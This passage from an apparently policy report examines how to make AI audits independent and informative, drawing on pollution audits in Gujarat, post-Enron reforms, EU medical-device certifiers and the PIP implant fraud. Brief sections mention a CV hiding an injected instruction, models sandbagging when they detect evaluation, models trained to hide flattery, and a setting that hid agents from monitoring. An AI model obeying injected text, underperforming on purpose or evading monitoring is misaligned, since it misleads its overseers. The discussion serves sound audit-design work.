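Honest reports also changed behaviour in Gujarat because the board punished the worst offenders. New York's hiring law sets no minimum ratio, so a more honest audit there would inform applicants and their lawyers but might not change the software. Gujarat had more audit firms willing to take part than the experiment needed, and there may not be a similar surplus of AI auditors. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or last longer than two years.

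### The reforms after Enron

American lawmakers took a different approach to financial audits. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of that for work other than the audit.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor. It also created an oversight board, the PCAOB, which decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects those firms' work and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress required only the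 partners in charge of an audit to rotate.

More than twenty years later, the evidence on these audits is mixed. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) conclude that auditors' opinions are extremely accurate and that serious misstatements seem to have become less common. They estimate that losses around corrections of serious misstatements come to about 0.025 per cent of the market's value a year, or $25 for every $100,000 of shares. Yet the PCAOB's inspectors found deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, a rate its chair called "unacceptably high".

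Both findings can be true, because the inspectors judge the auditor's work, not the company's accounts. As the accounting researcher Aobdia explains, a serious inspection finding means that the audit team did not do its job, whatever the quality of the accounts. An auditor can skip a test and still sign accounts that happen to be right. The inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower than 46 per cent.

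The reforms may not have caused the decline in misstatements. Accounting software and companies' own controls changed over the same period, and researchers can count only the misstatements that somebody discovered. Unlike in Gujarat, no group of companies stayed under the old rules for comparison. The American reforms are good evidence that a country can inspect auditors on a large scale, but weaker evidence about which limits on auditors' ties to clients make them honest.

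### The proposed requirements

The most detailed proposals for AI are in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which draws on finance, aviation and other industries. It mostly follows the American approach but proposes going further on the payment of auditors.

Disclosure is the least demanding requirement. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' financial stakes and affiliations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, already requires auditors to disclose possible conflicts of interest under its AEF-1 standard. A regulator or journalist who learns of a conflict can treat the auditor's report with more caution. But disclosure doesn't change the auditor's incentives, and an applicant rejected by the audited software can do little with the knowledge that the auditor also advises the company that made it.

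Brundage and colleagues also propose keeping audits strictly separate from consulting, as US law and the EU's platform rules already do to some extent. Otherwise, an auditor that had designed the CV company's bias tests could judge its own work, which India's new rules prohibit. But fewer firms may then want to do audits, since some of New York's bias auditors earn more from advice than from audits.

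A related rule caps the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. Other professions typically set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, all paying the same, would need at least seven clients to stay within 15 per cent and ten to stay within 10 per cent. There may be too few frontier developers for several audit firms to meet these limits, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher.

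Cooling-off periods deal with people who move between auditors and developers. Someone who hopes to join a company next year has a reason to audit it leniently now, and someone who has just left may be reviewing their own decisions. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions. These would reduce the number of eligible auditors in a field where so many experts have worked for a developer or own shares in one. As a compromise, they would let a recent employee do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor, under a lead auditor without such ties. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could be a front for the subcontractor, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

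Rotation limits the future fees at stake. In the earlier example, an auditor in its final permitted year would have no more audit fees to lose from the CV company. But as Duflo and colleagues point out, a reputation for leniency also attracts other clients, and rotation does not remove that reward. Rotation also costs money because each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning.

When a regulator assigns auditors, they are no longer rewarded for leniency, because companies can't pick the auditor they expect to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues are the main advocates of this approach. Its obvious drawback is that an auditor may lack the right expertise, as when a specialist in image recognition is assigned to audit a language model. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing at random from a shortlist of qualified firms. Brundage and colleagues recommend a milder remedy,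 standard contract terms that would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit: insurers, an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, or business customers in high-stakes sectors could pay instead. Insurers are attractive because they pay for the harm if the auditor gets the risk wrong. But an insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the harm its policies cover, so one that excluded discrimination claims would have little reason to fund a bias audit. A levy or public fund avoids this problem, but somebody has to set the amount and defend it against cuts. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

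Finally, an auditor needs protection from dismissal. Plants in Gujarat's experiment could not replace an assigned auditor to get a better report or a lower price. The fixed fee also protected the plants, because an auditor they could not replace could otherwise have charged them for a good report. In AI, losing access to a developer's models can be as serious as losing the contract. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their findings for fear that a developer will not let them test its next model, so the protection would have to cover future access too. Companies that could not dismiss a careless auditor would need another way to challenge it. The proposal lets them correct factual errors before publication and take unresolved disputes to arbitration.

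Assigning auditors to companies, paying them a fixed fee and rechecking their work reduced false reports when combined in a controlled experiment. These requirements have the best evidence behind them, but companies are likely to resist them most. Disclosure and cooling-off periods are also worth having because they are cheap or familiar.

### Grading independence

All of these requirements concern people and money. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (September 2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that such requirements are not enough for AI agents, which act with little supervision and which auditors increasingly use in their own work. They propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, which models, tools and hosting the auditor's AI shares with the system it checks (the "substrate"), and who could have altered the evidence.

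| Grade | Who audits | Shared AI components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | Same model version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate firm that the company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with outside witnesses, so later changes show |
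| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays | None; for example, models from several vendors plus fixed-rule checks | Records from secured hardware, which the provider cannot fabricate |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because a company that wants an undeserved good report needs only one weak point. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 0 if it ran the company's own model and relied on the system's account of itself. If the CV company paid an outside firm that used another vendor's model but had only the provider's logs, the audit would get a 1.

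The scheme makes it harder to call an audit independent just because another firm did it. But Ghanem and Al-Bander seem too generous to the EU's notified bodies, which they place in the top grade for who audits. Under the AI Act, a provider generally chooses and pays its notified body, which matches their description of grade 2. Audits with the same overall grade can also differ widely. In their model, some grade 1 audits catch about half the faults in the worst case and others catch none, so they want auditors to publish all three numbers.

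### Why an AI auditor may miss the same faults

Suppose the CV software runs on a language model that treats a career break as a sign of unreliability. If an auditor uses the same model to check whether the rankings are reasonable, it may well rate them as reasonable for the same reason. Or an applicant might hide an instruction in a CV telling the software to rank it first. If that works on the software, it is likely to work on an auditor built on the same model.

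Ghanem and Al-Bander express this with a formula. If the system and the auditor each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*:

chance that both miss a fault = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the system and the auditor each miss 10 per cent of faults (*p*) and their misses are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), both miss 1 per cent of faults, so the auditor catches 90 per cent of what the system missed. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5 per cent, and the auditor catches fewer than half of the faults the system missed. At a correlation of 1, it catches none of them.

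Adding more AI auditors has limited benefit when their judgments are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is equivalent to at most two independent auditors. An earlier study cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Those judges scored generated text, so the figure for audits could differ, but the result suggests that switching vendors only partly solves the problem. A person or an ordinary program that calculates impact ratios shares none of the model's components, though bad data can make their results wrong too.

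Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family would report only 5.9 per cent of the faults that the first agent missed and that left a trace in the logs. Nobody has measured this figure. They assume that 90 per cent of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, and that the team reports 60 per cent of what the second agent catches. With other plausible values, the figure ranges from 2 to 16 per cent. Under the same assumptions, an internal team with a different AI and tamper-proof records does better than an outside firm using the company's model family. That is a good reason not to judge an audit only by who pays for it, but it isn't a reason to prefer internal teams.

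### Does distance cost expertise?

Critics of strict independence can point out that the people who know a system best usually have ties to the company that made it. DeAngelo's formula shows when their knowledge outweighs their lack of independence. Suppose an auditor with close ties to the company finds 90 per cent of problems but reports only half of them, for a quality of 45 per cent. An outsider who finds 60 per cent and reports 95 per cent of those reaches 57 per cent. If the outsider finds only 40 per cent, the quality falls to 38 per cent, and the connected auditor is the better choice. In this example, the outsider is better if they find at least 48 per cent of the problems.

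There was no such trade-off in Gujarat. The same firms, with the same skills, reported more honestly once the plants no longer chose them, and the higher fee paid for measurements they had often skipped. Independence probably made the firms more likely to find problems as well as to report them. However, an engineer can sample a plant's waste water in a day, while an auditor may need months to understand how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models.

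Closeness to a client can also distort what an expert notices. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors are psychologically unable to remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Better incentives largely overcame this bias in Gujarat, but wishful thinking can distort a judgement about whether a model's safeguards are adequate more easily than it can distort a pollution reading.

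Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive. An AI regulator could assign an auditor for perhaps three to five years, at a fixed fee, and bar the company from dismissing it. The auditor would have time to learn the system, and the company would have no future fees to offer in return for a favourable report.

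## What must an auditor be able to see and test?

An auditor needs access to whatever would show the fault it is looking for. The outputs of hiring software can show that it ranks women lower, but not that the company tested one version and sold another. Deeper access usually helps, though in recent experiments more data sometimes helped more than access to the model's internals. Even with full access, testing has limits, since 1,000 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent.

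### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides auditors' access into levels, using a distinction from security and software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each word. White-box access includes the weights, the activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes an input) and the ability to train the model further. The paper adds a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documents and the company's own test results.

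Later proposals added logs, interviews with staff and the systems a company uses internally. For CV-ranking software, each kind of access could reveal some faults and miss others:

| What the auditor sees | A fault it can reveal | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Identical CVs score lower under a woman's name | A rare phrase that sends any CV to the top |
| Model internals | The model infers applicants' sex although the company deleted that field | Recruiters never question the ranking |
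| Training data and documents | The model learned from an employer that seldom hired older people | An undocumented update introduced a bug |
| Logs | The version in use differs from the one the auditor tested | Some applications never reached the software |
| Staff and internal systems | Engineers reported a flaw and a manager overruled them | A flaw that nobody at the company has noticed |

The main problem with relying on outputs is that there are too many possible inputs to try. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors have to guess which ones matter, so they tend to miss hidden triggers and unusual failures. With access to the model's weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, and search for failures directly. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

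Examining a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which the chatbot did not pander. Showing that the model's activations do not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an informative audit needs at least output testing. Cen and Alur point out that output testing shows how the system behaves, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. A bias audit should start with it, because the ranking is what affects applicants.

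Auditors also need information and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels that combine model access with information about the model. The lowest provides outputs and minimal information, the middle provides some internals and substantial information, and the highest provides full internals and comprehensive information. The paper also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of two Claude models had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but seldom have time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

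Some faults are visible only from inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. The evaluators could question the engineers who run a safety system, read internal messages, and compare the answers and messages with the official account. With such access at Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found that changing a single setting could hide AI agents' activity from the company's monitoring.

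### How much does deeper access help?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested the value of access in three simulated audits. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could access.

The first audit measured the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 simple models. For all but the smallest auditor networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

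In the second audit, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how reliably it rated false responses as more suspicious than honest ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5 however much data it had. An auditor with access to all the model's layers averaged nearly 0.7.

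The third audit looked for lies by four large language models. An auditor without access to internal layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 examples. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 after only 100 examples and 0.98 after 3,000. But the auditors had learned to recognise only one kind of lie. On other kinds, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one of them, more access made detection worse.

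An auditor checking the CV software for bias should therefore probably ask for more applicants' records before it asks for the weights. If it suspects the company of giving false answers, it needs access to the software's internals or some other check, such as testing the software through one of the company's customers. The exact figures may not carry over to real audits, because the models in the first two experiments were tiny and took only five inputs.

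Access to a model's internals helps only if auditors have tools that can interpret them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to hide behaviours such as flattery and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent did best with a tool that tried many varied prompts, while tools that read the internals helped with only some of the models.

### What a clean test result proves

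Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a simple approximation:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. If employers used the CV software on a million applications a year, it could mishandle 3,000 of them. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

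The limit is much looser for small groups. If 1 per cent of applicants have a foreign degree, 1,000 random tests will include about ten of them. Even if all ten pass, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as about 26 per cent (the 3/n approximation is slightly too high for so few tests). An auditor who is worried about these applicants has to deliberately test many more of them.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Testing a thousand copies of one CV in different fonts provides little more evidence than testing one. An applicant trying to cheat the software will look for the rare input that works, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against cheating. Casper and colleagues add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

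A system may also behave differently once customers are using it. Brundage and colleagues list many settings that a company can change without altering the model, including its standing instructions and filters, the tools it can use, and the rules that send some requests to another model. They call the resulting mismatch between the audited system and the one in use "configuration drift".

Test results can also mislead if the developer has seen the test cases, because it can correct the answers to those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, and a model might deliberately underperform to seem less dangerous. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep auditors' test questions or train on them without consent. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive data among the questions so that it is possible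 to check later whether a model was trained on them.

### The "Frontier AI Auditing" framework

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify. The framework covers developers of general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best, but not a company that only builds CV software on such a model. However, they argue that an audit of that company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

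The audits would cover four kinds of risk. Criminals or hostile states could misuse a system, for example in a cyberattack. The system could do something its developer did not intend, such as deleting important files. Thieves could steal the model's weights or users' data. People's relationships with AI could also cause harm, such as emotional dependence. The framework leaves out broader changes to society, including the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI.

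Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of its developer. The company may have a riskier model that only its staff use. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Its public service may have excellent security while the model weights behind it are poorly protected. Auditors would look at the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware records, for instance, could reveal a large training run that the company had not disclosed.

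The framework has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it would miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs of several model versions and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety policies | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
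| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internals, decision records and staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective use of good test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full internals, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
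| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company has ample resources and will exploit any chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 audits with verifying arms control treaties.

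In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers was AAL-2, which they expected to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

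The framework also calls for auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. An audit's conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change, such as the model version or its safety settings. Automated monitoring would track the settings continuously, while slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, might need a detailed review once or twice a year.

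Stating the level is useful because it prevents a company from presenting a three-week test as proof that it is safe. But the levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody seems to have measured how many more faults a higher level finds. Developers could pay for an experiment, like the backchecks in Gujarat, in which a second team audits the same company at AAL-2 and counts the faults the AAL-1 team missed. Even the cheapest level would cost too much for a small CV company, which needs a narrower audit of its product.

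### Standards and logs

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers part of what an audit needs. It describes a management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a procedure for correcting problems. A company can hire a certification body to check that it has such a system. As with the EU's quality management standard, a company can meet the requirements and still sell biased software.

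ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for certification bodies, including competence in AI and impartiality. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat it as a rule about who controls the auditor. The standard does not settle whether the company could have altered the evidence.

Neither standard gives an auditor a right to see a model's weights. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, comes closer. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, it requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. The auditor and the company still have to agree on how much access is enough.

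Tamper-evident logs show whether records have been altered. Software calculates a short digital fingerprint from the records and stores it with an outside witness. If anyone later changes a record, the fingerprint no longer matches. This would stop the CV company from rewriting an old score undetected after a complaint, but not from recording a false score originally. Preventing that requires secured hardware that creates the records itself, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander give records made this way their highest grade as evidence.

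A log that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a project that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page. A fingerprint of a partly read page would be valid, but it would cover only the part that was read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out. For the CV software, this would show whether the log included applicants whose files the program could not open.

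### Methods that are mostly still proposals

Faults can also arise between the parts of a system. The CV company's model might be sound, but the program that feeds it could drop the second page of every CV. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the research on audits that look for such faults. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that dealt with how an AI system's parts interact with each other, with other systems or with their surroundings.

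Of the 58 documents, 38 proposed or conceptualised an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Only 26 used the word "auditor", and many of these did not specify the auditor's position or qualifications. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification. The documents described more than 28 approaches for assessing 33 qualities, so two audits of the same product might have little in common.

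Nearly three-quarters of the audits took an internal approach. Davis and colleagues link this to the fact that outsiders often could not obtain the data or the model. They also found that some researchers claimed to have audited a system when they had measured only the accuracy of its model.

The field is probably more mature now than it appears in the review. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, so they may have missed work by companies and community groups. They also looked at only one type of audit. Even so, a law that only requires "an audit" would leave much for the company and its auditor to decide.

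### Secrets, security and privacy

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities can sometimes work out its size and design, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how between them. A hacker who stole an evaluator's password might be able to copy the weights or remove the safety controls. Training data can include personal information, and logs of job applications always include it.

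The trade-secret and privacy objections apply to different audits. Checking whether a developer has faked its answers requires access to the system's internals, which are often trade secrets. Checking CV-screening software for bias mostly requires its results and data about applicants, so the main concern is privacy. A company that cites trade secrets to refuse a bias audit therefore has a fairly weak case.

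One technical remedy is to let auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. Another, which Casper and colleagues describe, is to give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, and then run those tests on the real system. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but Brundage and colleagues report that it had worked only with small models not in commercial use.

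Auditors can examine more sensitive material in a secure room at the company, on the company's computers. Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments shows that other industries already do this. Banks give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to their systems. In American patent cases, experts may read a company's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices, but may not take copies away. These arrangements take staff time and make it easier for a company to watch the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests.

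Confidentiality agreements can bar auditors from disclosing what they remember. Developers can also require a waiting period before an auditor joins a competitor, like the one-year limit on some American bank examiners. Charnock and colleagues argue that auditors under such restrictions could pose less risk than employees, who may be free to go straight to a competitor.

A company could use confidentiality to hide bad news. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove only sensitive information from a report, and have the auditor state whether the cuts affect its conclusions. But they also mention contracts that let a developer withdraw before publication. Such contracts would recreate the problem in New York, where some employers paid for bias audits and then kept them private.

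Researchers who test a system without a contract also need protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing and safety research if the researchers follow established good practice.

Developers that invite auditors in also face a legal risk, because an audit may create evidence that others can use against them. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on what had gone wrong. Competitors that refuse audits don't create such evidence, and Charnock and colleagues warn that this could discourage developers from taking part while assessments are voluntary. A law requiring all developers to give access would remove that disadvantage.

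## What changes when third parties take over these duties?

When outside bodies certify or audit companies' products, the regulator has to supervise those bodies, and people harmed by a certified product may struggle to get compensation from anyone. In the EU, where private bodies have long certified medical devices, one certifier missed a fraud that ran for more than seven years. After legislators tightened the rules, getting a new certificate commonly took over a year.

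### Supervising the certifiers

Makers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices generally need a certificate from a notified body. At the end of 2025, 52 such bodies had about 13,600 clients between them, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). A government that relied on these bodies would supervise 52 organisations instead of thousands, which is attractive to AI regulators with few specialists.

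Officials also have to judge whether the body that certified a heart monitor, for example, has competent staff who examine the manufacturer's files properly, which is a different question from whether the monitor is safe. Medical device law requires the national authority to audit each body on site at least once a year and to review some of its assessments. The AI Act requires every EU state to have an authority that designates and monitors notified bodies, but it does not set a similar yearly schedule.

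A regulator learns little if it only counts certificates. Gujarat's pollution board received many audit reports, but it could not tell which ones were false until engineers repeated the measurements. An AI authority would also have to retest some certified systems.

A manufacturer may hire a notified body in any EU country, and the country that designated the body supervises it, even if the manufacturer is in another. The best-known failure involved a German certifier and a factory in France.

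### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world and hired TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system and the design of its implants. In its design file, PIP named a medical-grade gel from the supplier NuSil. But from October 2002, according to the criminal investigation, it filled many of its implants with an unapproved gel. In *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe this gel as a much cheaper industrial silicone that PIP used at random, so a woman could not know which gel she had without an operation.

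TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never had the implants tested. German courts also found that it had never inspected PIP's business records, but French courts found that its auditors had checked the purchasing department.

Those purchasing records should have alerted the auditors. In 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP had deleted its purchases of the other gel from its database but left the NuSil figures intact. An auditor who compared gel purchases with implant production would have seen that the implants must contain something else, and could have confirmed this with the supplier.

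The French appeal court concluded that a surprise visit would also have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The French health products agency received information about possible problems in 2009, inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved gel. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland argues that it was also a victim of PIP's fraud. The company points out that PIP deceived health authorities too, and maintains that its own role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. The criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded TÜV, but a defrauded certifier can still have been careless in failing to notice the fraud.

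The same problem could arise with AI. A maker of facial recognition software might state in its file that it trained the model on licensed photographs, while its invoices showed that it had bought far too few. A notified body that examined only the file would miss the discrepancy.

### Who is liable when a certified product does harm?

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so many of the women sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and claimed €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

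The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

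The weakness of this ruling is that it gives a body little reason to look for evidence, since the body must act on evidence but has no general duty to seek it. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubt that announced visits alone would uncover a fraud like PIP's and ask how TÜV could have learned of it except from public information.

German and French courts then reached different results. In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV knew, or should have known, about the fraud before her operation. In France, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability and admitted the claims of 13,456 women (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It turned away another 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified model.

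In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, agreed that TÜV had breached its duties, since the gap in the gel purchases should have prompted a surprise visit. But it overturned other parts of the judgment. The appeal court had blamed TÜV for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the gap in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the case to another appeal court, more than 13 years after the fraud came to light.

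Liability on this scale could change how a certifier behaves. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports a smaller case, in which a French court ordered TÜV to pay 13 victims an average of €16,555 each. The same average payment to all 13,456 women would have totaled about €223 million. A certifier facing such a bill would have good reason to compare what a client buys with what it produces, but it might also raise its fees or refuse risky clients.

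The AI Act does not settle who would pay compensation. It generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but medical device law had a similar rule, and the Court held that that rule did not by itself entitle patients to compensation. Someone wrongly arrested because of a certified facial recognition system would probably have to rely on national law, so the result could again depend on the country. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not make notified bodies liable for defective products.

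### The bottleneck in medical devices

Since May 2021, stricter EU rules for medical devices have required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and to test samples of its devices. The AI Act's later procedure for notified bodies lacks this safeguard. It requires periodic audits but not unannounced visits, and it leaves further tests to the body's discretion.

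The certifiers themselves had to qualify again under the new rules. Only 18 had done so by the end of 2020, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies. By the end of 2022, Team-NB's members had received 9,615 applications and issued 2,439 certificates. Legislators feared that hospitals would lose devices they needed, so in 2023 they gave manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, instead of May 2024.

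A later survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 52 notified bodies had received 31,902 applications and issued 18,010 certificates by February 2026. The difference between the two figures does not equal the number of applications still waiting, because more than 9,700 applications were for changes to existing certificates and one application can lead to several certificates.

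Waiting times are clearer evidence. Among bodies that had issued a certificate covering only the quality system, 62 per cent reported a wait of 13 to 18 months after signing the contract. For a certificate that also covered the product, 51 per cent reported 13 to 18 months, 31 per cent 19 to 24 months and 10 per cent more than two years.

Manufacturers seem to cause much of this delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies considered more than half of the files they received to be complete, and in the earlier survey 48 reported that manufacturers had asked to submit documents late. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that files spend 58 per cent of the time with the manufacturer and 42 per cent with the notified body. These figures come from the notified bodies, which have an interest in blaming their clients. Even by these figures, though, a 15-month certification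 includes about six months with the notified body.

The shortage of certifiers has also eased. In December 2025, 48 of the 52 bodies were accepting new clients. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* that staffing had fallen because there was less work. So certification can take more than a year even when most certifiers have room for new clients. I3CGlobal, a consultancy, reports in *EU MDR & IVDR Update* that the EU has now set maximum times for stages of the review.

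If the CV company, whose software changes every month, had to wait 15 months for approval, the certified model might be obsolete before its first sale. Outside assessment of such products would need to be faster and cover planned updates in advance.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

It is unclear how many notified bodies EU states had designated under the AI Act by late 2026, but designation was behind schedule a year earlier. The European Commission's proposal to amend the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), lists delays in designating conformity assessment bodies among the problems that could jeopardise the high-risk rules. At the time, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the skills these bodies need and how states should designate them.

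The shortage helped justify postponing the rules, but it explains only part of the delay. Providers of hiring software do not need a notified body, so for them the missing standards and guidance were a better reason to wait. The shortage matters more for facial recognition and for AI in products such as medical devices.

The Commission wanted to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, but legislators chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the rules will start whether or not enough notified bodies are ready.

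The amendment should make it easier for existing certifiers to move into AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of the political agreement by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes a single route for certifiers to be designated under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for it. Under the Commission's proposal, a certifier could submit one application and undergo one assessment for both. Codes will show which types of AI each certifier may assess.

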